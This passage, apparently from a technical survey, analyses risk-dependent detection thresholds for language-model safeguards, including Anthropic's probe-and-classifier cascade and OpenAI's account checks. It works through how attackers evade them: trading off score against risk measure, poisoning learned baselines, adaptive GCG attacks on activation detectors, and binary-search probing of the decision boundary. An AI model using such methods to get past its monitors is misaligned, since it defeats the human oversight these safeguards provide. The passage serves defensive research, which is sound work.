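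Much of that success came from memorised templates. After a language model paraphrased the benchmark's stock sentences, CRA-Net's AUROC fell to 0.83 and its false positive rate rose to 42.5%. A variant trained to ignore the type of attack kept an AUROC of 0.92 on both the original and the paraphrased benchmark, but still flagged 17.5% of the paraphrased harmless conversations. When Mishra and colleagues left one of the three attack types out of the original network's training, it did worse than chance on two of the three.

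Drift was also misleading on real conversations. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.08 at separating human-written attacks from ordinary chats of the same length, so it nearly always scored the harmless chats as riskier. People often change the subject, and drift responds more to variety of topic than to harm. A threshold tied to this score would favour attackers, as would one tied to perplexity.

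Calibration made a large difference. On an expanded benchmark with five types of attack, a threshold of 0.476, chosen to catch 90% of attacks, flagged every harmless chat in a sample of real conversations. Mishra and colleagues then used 1,000 such chats to choose a threshold of 0.492. At that setting, the network flagged none of the chats and caught every attack in the test set. They recommend it for deployment, but there are two reasons for caution. They measured the false positive rate on the same chats they used to choose the threshold, so the zero is not an independent measurement. The paper also reports a detection rate of 90% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one, but raising a threshold cannot catch more attacks, so the two figures cannot both describe the same model on the same conversations.

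On 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, CRA-Net usually scored attacks higher than harmless chats, with an AUROC of 0.92. But at the threshold carried over from the synthetic data, it caught only 21% of the attacks. Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety model that reads the whole transcript, had an AUROC of 0.997, but it takes more computation and gives no running score.

Mishra and colleagues describe tests in which an attacker inserts harmless turns, rewords requests to reduce drift or hides the names of entities, but they report no results from these tests. They call it an open question whether a detector that combines different signals takes meaningfully more effort to evade than one that uses a single signal.

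### Escalation instead of refusal

A weak signal may not justify refusing a request, but it can justify a closer check. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 0.1% and a miss counts as 100 false alarms. Suppose also that running a second check counts as one hundredth of a false alarm, and that the check catches 90% of the attacks sent to it and raises few false alarms of its own. Under the decision rule, escalation is then worthwhile when the likelihood ratio exceeds (0.01 / 90) · 999, or about 0.11, compared with 10 for refusing outright.

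Anthropic uses this approach to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the output together with the prompt. This increased the safeguard's compute use by half, so they added a first stage that uses less compute.

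In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations at each token as the model writes and averages it over recent tokens. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

and the system refuses if z is too high. Among escalated exchanges, the classifier therefore has a moving threshold. Each extra point from the probe lowers the classifier score needed for a refusal by about 1.2 points.

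Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If the system had refused every exchange the probe escalated, the refusal rate would have been about 110 times as high. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.0.

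Paid red-teamers, who try to break a system so that its developer can fix it, tested robustness by looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

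| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

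Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method worked on all eight questions. The final system clearly uses less compute, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, 198,000 attempts would yield one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the reward scheme and questions changed between some of the tests.

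The two-classifier cascade also shows the limits of counting what paid red-teamers find. None of them found a method that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Evading the earlier system also made the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 follow the instructions of two attacks, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

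An attacker can defeat a cascade by keeping the probe's score low enough that the second stage never runs. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The red-teaming results are consistent with this, but they measure the whole system rather than the probe alone.

Some cascades escalate an input when the first stage's classification is uncertain, even if its suspicion score is not especially high. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this to diffusion language models, which produce a whole passage at once and refine it over many steps. A linear probe classifies the model's internal state at every step, and the monitor counts the steps where the probe's score is close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose a score above zero means unsafe, any score within 0.5 of zero counts as close, and the scores over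 five steps are 2.0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.5. Three steps are close, so if the limit is two, the monitor sends the input to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch containing those steps. If the count is within the limit, the monitor uses the majority vote of the linear probe's classifications across all the steps.

The count predicts difficulty well. At one setting, the small probe's F1 was about 30 points lower on inputs with the most close steps than on those with the fewest. Adversarial prompts made up 47% of one benchmark but 64% to 88% of the prompts escalated from it. Across four models and two datasets, the full monitor beat the best competing probe by 1.4 to 3.5 points of F1. Escalation alone contributed about one point on average, and the rest of the gain depended on also training the larger probe on hesitant cases. A fine-tuned language model still did better on data from a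 new source, with an F1 of 80 against 72 to 75 in one test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who keeps the count low would never face the larger probe.

A system can also vary the strength of its safety response without flagging any prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a gate that reads the model's internal representation of a prompt and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. This number scales a safety adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce refusals and other safe answers. Setting g to 0 leaves the model unchanged, while 0.2 applies a fifth of the adapter's change. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method cut the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests from 32.3% to 0.5%. The model also scored about seven points higher on school mathematics than it did with safety training that applied to every prompt. A false alarm may make the answer only slightly worse.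 However, an attacker who lowers g weakens the defence gradually, without needing to cross a threshold.

### Account records and verified identity

All of these systems compute risk from what the sender writes and how the model reacts to it, which is not enough for some requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in one's code, which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to break into it. The likelihood ratio of such a request is close to 1, so the decision depends almost entirely on the prior and the stakes.

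OpenAI uses account records to limit access. Its *Cybersecurity checks* covers API models that the company rates High or Critical for cyber capability. Automated systems look for suspicious activity in a customer's traffic, and OpenAI may temporarily revoke access if the activity exceeds set thresholds. If a customer organisation attaches an identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off a single user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI also blocks individual requests from customers whose agreements prevent it from retaining their data.

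The page does not give the thresholds or say whether one suspicious request makes the system stricter about the next. Accumulation still works much like a running sum, because each suspicious request brings the account closer to losing access. A provider can also compare an account's queries to catch someone testing small variations. An earlier page, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, described a milder response for GPT-5.3-Codex, in which risky requests went to a less capable model. At the time, OpenAI planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, but its current API rules still include both.

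Trusted Access relaxes the safeguards for people whom OpenAI has reviewed. It began as a pilot in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels: Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI ties Blue approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. Red requires more than identity verification. On GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to any API request that omits the access setting, even if the customer is approved.

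Decision theory supports this arrangement. Attackers probably make up a smaller share of verified defenders than of other users, which lowers the prior. Defenders also have legitimate reasons to send requests that would be unusual from anyone else, which lowers the likelihood ratio. A request to develop an exploit is weaker evidence against a professional penetration tester than against a random member of the public.

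The stakes still limit how far the safeguards relax. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* reports OpenAI's own test results on advanced tasks such as bypassing authentication. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests, Daybreak Blue completed 2%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Blue approval made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber's higher rate may reflect its training as well as its more relaxed safeguards.

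### What the signals cost an attacker

Some signals are harder for an attacker to change than others. Rewording a prompt or steering a conversation back to its opening topic takes a little effort. A clean account record takes time to build, although an attacker who behaves well for long enough may also shift the baseline that a detector learns from that account. A verified identity requires documents, a credible affiliation and some exposure to legal action. If a signal is hard for an attacker to obtain, the prior based on it is more likely to stay accurate after attackers learn the rule.

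But an attacker pays that cost for each account, not for each message. Suppose an approved account costs $2,000 and the provider closes it after 20 suspicious requests. An attacker who needs 500 suspicious requests to find a working prompt has to buy 25 accounts, for $50,000. An attacker who develops the prompt on another system and only sends the finished version to the target needs one account, for $2,000. A costly identity therefore raises the cost of searching on the target much more than the cost of using an attack that already works.

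A stolen account comes with its owner's good record and verified status, so the thief gets the most lenient threshold. OpenAI requires people who apply to Daybreak as individuals to set up its Advanced Account Security first, which makes theft harder but doesn't stop an approved user from misusing their access. Monitoring after approval can catch both, and OpenAI lists it among its controls, along with legal attestations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

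Verified status is also less informative when the account holder did not write the request. In June 2026, OpenAI prohibited customers with Trusted Access from reselling it or passing requests through for others. It has since allowed approved partners to use the models in work for their own clients. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, the partner keeps control of the access, and the safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight. Prompt injection creates a similar problem for AI agents, because an account's good record is no evidence of who wrote the web pages its agent reads. OpenAI advises developers to check each sensitive action an agent proposes against the approved scope, and to deny it if no review is available.

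The remaining problem is that legitimate users can be wrongly restricted. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may flag genuine security research while it is still calibrating them, and it lets customers appeal if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends. Rules that count flags are more likely to wrongly suspend people who send many requests. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, independently each time, and a provider suspends any account with three flags in a week. Someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of being wrongly suspended in a given week, while someone who sends 1,000 has an 8% chance. An organisation whose 50 employees each send 100 messages through one shared account has an 88% chance. Counting flags separately for each employee would bring each one's chance back to about 1 in 6,500.

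## What an attacker who knows the rule can do

A sender gets a more lenient threshold for a clean record, a verified identity or a calm conversation. An attacker who knows this can try to change either the score or whatever sets the threshold. Under most moving thresholds, changing one is enough, so the attacker can pick whichever is easier.

### Two quantities, one score

A detector with a moving threshold flags x when s(x) > τ(r(x)). Subtracting the threshold from both sides gives a combined score:

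c(x) = s(x) − τ(r(x))

The detector flags x when c(x) > 0, so the threshold is zero for every input. This step works for any shape of τ, including straight lines, curves and steps. In the example rule, moving the constant to the other side gives s + 0.4r > 0.9.

Input B, with s = 0.7 and r = 0.8, has a combined score of 1.02, which is 0.12 too high. The attacker can lower s by 0.12, to 0.58. Lowering r by 0.3, to 0.5, also works, because each point of r counts for 0.4. The attacker can also lower both, s by 0.06 and r by 0.15.

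An attacker who knows s, r and τ can calculate c, and can therefore use any method that searches for harmful inputs with a low s to search for ones with a low c instead. The threshold differs from one input to the next, but the attacker can calculate it before sending anything.

Designers sometimes use the same equivalence in the other direction. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained only on harmless examples. It reads a language model's internal activations at the end of the model's answer, finds the nearest of 50 to 200 clusters of harmless examples, and uses the distance from that cluster's centre as the score. A single threshold worked badly across these clusters. On Llama-3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of harmless examples overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough data to judge, and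 more than half in seven others.

Chen and colleagues therefore replaced s with a·s + b, fitted a separate a and b for each cluster, and compared the result with a single threshold t. Where a is positive, this is the same as comparing s with (t − b)/a, a threshold that moves with the cluster. They also allowed a to be negative, because in some clusters the harmful examples lie closer to the centre than the harmless ones. In those clusters, the detector flags inputs whose original score is too low.

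A moving threshold can still be useful after it is turned into a fixed one, because the combined score can rank inputs better than s did. Rescaling every score with the same a and b keeps the scores in the same order, but using separate constants can change it. Chen and colleagues tested this on data that included two kinds of harmless text missing from the detector's training. Before rescaling, the simpler of their two detectors had an AUROC between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, so on some models it scored the new harmless text as more suspicious than the attacks. After they fitted the constants on 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless text, along with ordinary harmless data, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on all six models.

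The test used the same two kinds of harmless text as the fitting, and the attacks came from existing collections that nobody had built with the constants in mind. The result is good evidence that a moving threshold can improve accuracy, but the test didn't measure how the detector performs against attackers who know the rule.

### When the risk measure constrains the attacker

A detector could instead apply two separate tests and flag any input with s above 0.58 or r above 0.5. To get input B past both tests, an attacker would have to lower s by 0.12 and r by 0.3. Under the moving threshold, either change is enough, because a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on the other. However, the detector with separate tests would also flag every harmless user whose text has r above 0.5.

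The attacker's cost under the moving threshold depends on the price of each change. Suppose it costs $10 to lower s by 0.1 and $2 to lower r by 0.1. Getting input B through costs $12 by lowering s or $6 by lowering r, so the attacker lowers r. If lowering r cost $5 for each 0.1, that route would cost $15, and the attacker would lower s instead. Making r more expensive to lower therefore can't raise the attacker's cost above the price of lowering s.

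This can still improve on a fixed threshold. With τ fixed at 0.7, input B would pass unchanged. But the fixed threshold would flag a harmful input with s = 0.8 and r = 0.2, which passes under the moving threshold of 0.82. The example rule makes evasion harder for attackers who start with a high r and can't easily lower it, and easier for those who start with a low r or can easily reach one.

If the attacker can't change r, the moving threshold works as its proponents intend. An attacker whose r is fixed at 0.8 faces a threshold of 0.58 on every attempt, while an ordinary user faces a higher one.

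Changing s can also change r. If an attacker disguises a request in strange wording, the detector may no longer recognise the topic, but the text looks odder. If r rises by as much as s falls, input B has to lose 0.2 from s instead of 0.12, because it passes only once s has fallen to 0.5 and r has risen to 1. Even if r rose by more than s fell, the required drop in s would still be at most 0.2, since r cannot exceed 1 and any input with s at 0.5 passes. If plainer wording instead lowers s and r by equal amounts, a fall of about 0.086 in each is enough.

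A designer who wants r to hinder attackers should therefore look for a quantity that gets worse whenever the attacker improves the score, and let τ fall far enough for that to matter. Even then, the attacker needs only one harmful input that passes. If a rule excludes 99% of the harmful inputs that used to pass, an attacker who knows the rule can still aim directly at the remaining 1%. The percentage matters much more for an attacker who has to find that 1% by sending queries.

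### Steering the risk measure

How an attacker lowers r depends on who controls the data used to compute it. If the designer computes r from the text, which the attacker writes, the attacker can add ordinary words to lower an average such as perplexity. If r comes from an account's record, the attacker has to build, buy or steal an account whose record gives a low r.

Rules with a few large steps are especially easy to exploit. In Cloudflare's three example rules, lower scores are more suspicious. A prompt with a score of 35 is blocked if it probably comes from a bot and contains personal data, because the limit is then 40. Removing the personal data, such as a phone number, lowers the limit to 30, so the prompt passes at the same score. Under a continuous rule such as τ = 0.9 − 0.4r, a small change in r moves the threshold only slightly, so removing a single detail doesn't cause a large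 jump.

The risk measure can also come from the model's internal state. In the version of Chen and colleagues' detector with separate constants, r is in effect the cluster an input falls into. On each of the six models, two to nine clusters held half of the harmful examples, and one to three other clusters held half of the new harmless text. The fitting can lower scores in the clusters full of new harmless text without lowering them where the known attacks are. The detector could therefore treat a harmful input that landed in a cluster full of harmless text more leniently than the attacks used to fit the constants.

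In some designs, the attacker can't change part of the risk measure. CPD Online, the running-sum detector, computes its baseline from the system prompt, which the developer writes. Someone who sends only a user message can change the entropies that the detector compares with this baseline, but not the baseline itself. If a detector learns its baseline from user traffic instead, attackers can change the baseline too.

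### Corrupting a learned baseline

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in a detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, treated those patterns as normal, and flagged traffic that departed too far from them. An attacker who planned to flood one route could first send junk traffic along it. The detector would then treat large variation on that route as normal, so the later flood would look less unusual.

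In the gradual version, which the researchers called a boiling frog attack, the attacker adds a little more junk traffic each time the detector retrains, so each period looks much like the one before. This takes longer but needs less junk at any one time. Rubinstein and colleagues found that moderate amounts of junk traffic substantially raised the attacker's chance of evading the detector.

Ordinary principal component analysis finds the patterns with the highest variance, and a few extreme values can dominate the variance. Their defence, ANTIDOTE, instead used the median absolute deviation, the same measure of spread that CPD Online computes from the system prompt, and also based its threshold on robust estimates. Poisoning had little effect on ANTIDOTE.

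In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) and *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012), Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov worked out how fast an attacker can move a baseline. Their detector keeps the average position, or centre, of the inputs it has accepted and flags anything farther than a radius R from it. The attacker makes the fastest progress with inputs just inside the boundary, on the side of the planned attack. The detector accepts each one and moves its centre a little toward the attack.

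The size of each move depends on how much history the detector keeps. Suppose it starts with n accepted inputs and never forgets any. The attacker's mth input then moves the centre by R/(n + m), and m inputs together move it by about

R · ln(1 + m/n)

With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes about 1,700 inputs, but moving it by five takes about 147,000. Each input moves the centre less than the last one did because it is weighed against more history.

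A detector that never discounts past inputs also adapts slowly when harmless traffic changes, so designers often limit the total weight of its history. This makes it easier for an attacker to shift the detector too. If the history always has the weight of 1,000 inputs, each attack input moves the centre by R/1,000, so moving it by five radii takes only 5,000 inputs.

Honest traffic limits the attacker more firmly than long memory does. Let ν be the attacker's share of the inputs that the detector learns from, and let d be the distance the centre has moved. Attack inputs push the centre outwards in proportion to νR, and honest inputs pull it back in proportion to (1 − ν)d. The two forces balance when

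d = R · ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.11 of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. One who supplies half can move it by a full radius.

This limit assumes that the detector keeps learning from honest users. As the centre moves away from their inputs, the detector may start to flag them and leave them out of the average, which weakens their pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered a detector that stops learning when its false positive rate passes a set level. They proved that this bounds the attacker's gain, and their experiments with real web traffic and exploits closely matched the bounds.

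The same calculation applies to a risk measure based on how unusual an input is. Most attackers supply a tiny share of the data if the baseline comes from all of a provider's users, but an account's owner supplies all of it if the baseline comes from that account's history. In that case ν is 1, the limit disappears, and only the length of the detector's memory slows the owner down. A thief who has just taken over the account has had no time to change the baseline, so a personal baseline works much better against thieves than against patient owners.

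### Tests on image detectors, 2017 to 2020

Researchers in image recognition tested many detectors against informed attackers before language models made the question urgent. The attacker has to fool the classifier and evade the detector with the same image. This is similar to keeping an attack harmful while lowering its combined score.

One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks combined the two aims of fooling the classifier and evading the detector. It targeted a defence by Gong and colleagues, which used a second neural network to tell altered images of handwritten digits from natural ones and caught 98% of attacks from people who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner joined the two networks into one function with eleven possible outputs, ten for the digits and one for "altered". Any image that this function labelled as the wrong digit met both aims. The attack succeeded every time, with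 little extra distortion.

Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner examined, five added no robustness against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On small colour photographs, no detector forced the attacker to make a visible change. Carlini and Wagner also warn that the most obvious way to set up an attack often makes a detector look much stronger than it is, so an attack may fail more because the search was poor than because the defence was strong.

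Two detectors published in 2019 used more elaborate statistics. In *The Odds Are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added random noise to an image and measured how the classifier's preference between classes changed. With altered images, the noise tended to push the preference back towards the correct class. They standardised this change separately for each pair of classes, so the threshold on the raw measurement in effect moved with the class the classifier had chosen. On the colour photographs, the detector caught 99% of altered images at a false positive rate of 1%.

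Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) evaded the detector in *Are Odds Really Odd?* by altering images so that their class scores imitated those of natural images. The detector caught fewer than 2.2% of these images, even at a false positive rate of 5%. They then trained a new detector on the imitations, and an attack aimed at that detector evaded it too.

The other 2019 detector, from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2019), comes closest to a design in which improving one quantity makes another worse. It accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the classifier's answer and a deliberate search quickly finds a nearby image that the classifier gets wrong. Both are usual for natural images. An altered image that only just crosses into the wrong class tends to fail the noise test. Pushing it deeper into that class makes it more stable, but a search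 then needs more steps to find another mistake. Hu and colleagues expected attackers to fail one test or the other, and reported high accuracy even when the attacker knew the whole mechanism.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, including both 2019 detectors. Their attack on the two-criteria detector targeted the whole defence but concentrated on the parts that mattered most, and used an objective that better indicated whether the attack would succeed.

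The two criteria conflict along the route that ordinary attacks take, but inputs can satisfy both, as natural images do. The defence would have been secure only if the classifier had correctly labelled every such input within the permitted distance of the original.

This is the best available test of the claim that joint constraints stop informed attackers, because the two criteria were meant to conflict, an image had to pass both, and the people who broke the defence had not designed it. The work being tested was also careful, since the designers of nearly all thirteen defences had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than those. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

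The test doesn't measure how much harder the constraints made the search. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that each defence was much weaker than its designers had claimed, and they did not try to reduce every model's accuracy to zero or compare how much effort different attacks took. Images are also easier to adjust than text, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace whole tokens in a prompt. Constraints that barely slow an attack on images could therefore slow one on a language model more.

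### Tests on language-model detectors in 2026

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on detectors that read a language model's internal state. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and adapted GCG to evade the detector as well as jailbreak the model. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts.

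They began with four existing detectors. HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's activations match those that usually precede a refusal. HSF is a small classifier that reads the last layer. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's behavior would change if its weights changed slightly. SaP sets linear limits around the activations of safe prompts and flags any input that breaks at least one of them.

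SaP is the most relevant of these to joint constraints, because an input has to satisfy every one of its limits. Its detection rate still fell to zero on both models. The number of limits matters less than how much freedom they leave the attacker. Zhang and colleagues explain that an attacker who satisfies every limit still has a great deal of freedom, because the activations have so many dimensions.

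They designed their own detector, MTK, to be harder to evade. It compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts at every layer of the model. At each layer, it sorts the reference prompts by their distance from the new one and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. Harmless prompts tend to stay close to other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks often start near malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts scores the whole sequence of ranks, and MTK compares that score with a fixed threshold.

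The table gives the share of adaptive attacks each detector caught, and the share that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

| Detector | Llama-2 7B, caught | Llama-2 7B, jailbroke and escaped | Vicuna 7B, caught | Vicuna 7B, jailbroke and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
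| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

Against the four older detectors, the attacks succeeded undetected an average of 60% of the time on Llama-2 and 88% on Vicuna. MTK did far better, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as highly robust to adaptive attacks. But the comparison is less even than the table suggests, because GCG uses gradients to decide which changes to try. It can use the gradients of the HiddenDetect, HSF and SaP scores directly. MTK's ranks change in jumps and provide no usable gradient, so the attacks on MTK pursued substitute objectives, such as moving the activations closer to harmless reference prompts and farther from malicious ones.

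Tramèr and colleagues met this difficulty in several image defences. Their remedies include replacing the awkward step with a smooth approximation and using a search that does not need gradients. They also warn that an attack can fail because its objective does not track success well, even if the search works perfectly. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitute objectives of their own on Llama-2, but they report no search guided by MTK's actual score. Their results show that MTK resists those three attacks, but not that it resists informed attackers in general.

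The reported average detection rate for these attacks, 85%, also overstates how well MTK detects jailbreaks that work. One of the three objectives almost never produced a working jailbreak once the search gave more weight to evasion. At seven of its nine settings, its attacks jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time, and MTK caught every attempt. Without this objective, the average is about 80%.

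The most useful evidence for MTK comes from one of those two. As the search put more weight on evasion, MTK's detection rate fell from 80% to 29%, but the share of attempts that jailbroke the model also fell, from 62% to 21%. None of the three attacks, at any setting, got more than 19% of attempts past both the model's refusals and the detector. For these attacks at least, evading the detector conflicted with jailbreaking the model, as proponents of joint constraints would hope.

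A success rate of 13% to 19% per attempt is still high if an attacker can keep trying. At 13%, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true rate could be lower. But an attacker with a private copy of the model and the detector can test prompts without the defender seeing the failures, then send only the one that worked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak's activations close to harmless ones at every layer, which would violate MTK's basic assumption.

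Chen and colleagues tested their cluster-based detector against a published jailbreak attack that adapts to the model it targets, using 50 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 49 of them with Llama-3 8B and 47 with a smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, and the detector flagged none of the attempts. The attacker had full access to the model but tried only to stop it from refusing, not to lower the detector's score. An attacker who also targeted the score should do at least as well, so they claim only to detect new attacks by people who aren't trying to evade the detector.

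The detector failed despite an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3 8B across three collections of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues point out that AUROC measures how well a score ranks a fixed set of inputs, while an attacker only needs to find inputs below one threshold. They attribute the failure to static defences in general, in which the designer commits to a rule and the attacker responds to it. The rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r is also static. But Chen and colleagues ran the attack only against the single-threshold version, so their results don't show whether separate constants for each cluster would have caught any of the 96 successful jailbreaks.

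## What a moving threshold does to the cost of searching by queries

An attacker with a private copy of the detector can calculate the combined score of any input, but one who sees only a service's responses has to learn about the rule by sending queries. Each query takes time, leaves a record and may cost money. A moving threshold makes evasion harder for this second attacker if it increases the number of queries needed or makes each one more burdensome.

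### Ten verdicts to find a boundary

Suppose an attacker has one input that passes and another that the detector flags, along with a series of versions that gradually turn the first into the second. Somewhere in the series the verdict switches. The attacker can find the switch by querying the detector with the version halfway along, keeping the half whose ends get different verdicts, and repeating. Each query halves the part of the series left to search, so ten queries reduce it to about a thousandth of its original length.

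A moving threshold doesn't change this count. Take the rule τ = 0.9 − 0.4r and a series of inputs that runs from one with s = 0.5 and r = 0.2 to input B, with s = 0.7 and r = 0.8. If s and r rise steadily, then at a fraction t of the way along, s + 0.4r equals 0.58 + 0.44t, which reaches 0.9 at t = 0.727. The input at t = 0.5 passes, the detector flags the one at 0.75, and the inputs at 0.625 and 0.6875 pass. These four verdicts show that the detector starts flagging somewhere between 0.6875 and 0.75. With a fixed threshold of 0.62 on s, it would start at t = 0.6, and four verdicts would narrow that point down to an equally small range. The search uses only verdicts, so the attacker doesn't need to know about r.

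Under some rules, the verdict switches several times along one series, for instance if r rises and then falls. The search still ends at one of these switches, because it always keeps one version that passes and one that does not. The search is shorter for text because text changes in whole words. With 30 intermediate versions, five verdicts are enough.

A full attack repeats this search along many lines, because the input at which the verdict switches may no longer be harmful. If it takes 100 lines to find one that works, the attack needs about 1,000 verdicts whether the threshold is fixed or moving. A moving threshold can increase the number of lines needed by letting fewer harmful inputs pass, but so can a lower fixed threshold.

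Learning an entire moving threshold takes more queries than learning a fixed one. Suppose the attacker can calculate s and r but does not know the constants 0.9 and 0.4. To determine both, the attacker must find where the verdict switches at two different values of r, which takes about 20 queries instead of ten. A rule with ten separate steps would take about 100. But an attacker who wants to get one harmful input through needs to learn only the part of the boundary near that input.

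The search also gets harder if r depends on the sender's record, because searching changes that record. Suppose each flag raises r by 0.1, which lowers the threshold by 0.04. A search that takes ten verdicts might produce five flags, which would lower the threshold by 0.2. The attacker can then buy a new account, where r is lower. The threshold there is higher, so any input that passed on the old account will also pass.

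### Adding noise to the threshold

A designer can make each verdict less informative by adding a fresh random number to the threshold for every query. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the attacker wants to locate the boundary to within δ, each comparison needs on the order of

(σ / δ)²

repeats. With a spread of 0.05 and a resolution of 0.01, that is 25.

The formula follows from how slowly an average converges. With normally distributed noise, the detector flags an input whose combined score is 0.01 above the boundary about 58% of the time, and an input exactly on the boundary half the time. After 25 repeats, a majority vote puts the first input on the correct side about 79% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 105 repeats. Resolving a difference of 0.005 instead of 0.01 takes four times as many repeats for the same accuracy.

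Without noise, narrowing a range of 1 to less than 0.01 takes seven queries. Repeating each query 25 times raises the total to 175, though an attacker would repeat only the later queries, since the early ones are too far from the boundary for the noise to matter. The increase comes from the noise, so adding the same noise to a fixed threshold would have the same effect.

Noise also helps an attacker who can resend the same input. An input 0.05 above the average threshold never passes without noise, but with a spread of 0.05 it passes about 16% of the time, so the attacker would need about six attempts on average. A harmless input 0.05 below the average threshold has the same 16% chance of being flagged. Noise is therefore most useful when the attacker needs to measure the boundary precisely, and when something else prevents them from resending the same text.

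### What a returned score adds

A service that returns scores reveals much more than one that returns only verdicts. A score rounded to three decimal places can take about 1,000 values, so a single response can carry as much information as ten verdicts. The attacker can also see from the score that a change helped even when the verdict stays the same, for example when a flagged input's combined score falls from 1.10 to 1.08.

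A moving threshold can make this feedback misleading if the service returns s but not r. Suppose a rewording lowers s from 0.72 to 0.68 but raises r from 0.5 to 0.7. The lower s looks like progress, but s + 0.4r has risen from 0.92 to 0.96, so the input is now farther from passing. An attacker who follows s alone will waste queries on changes like this, while one who can estimate r, or who also checks the verdicts, will notice that they don't help.

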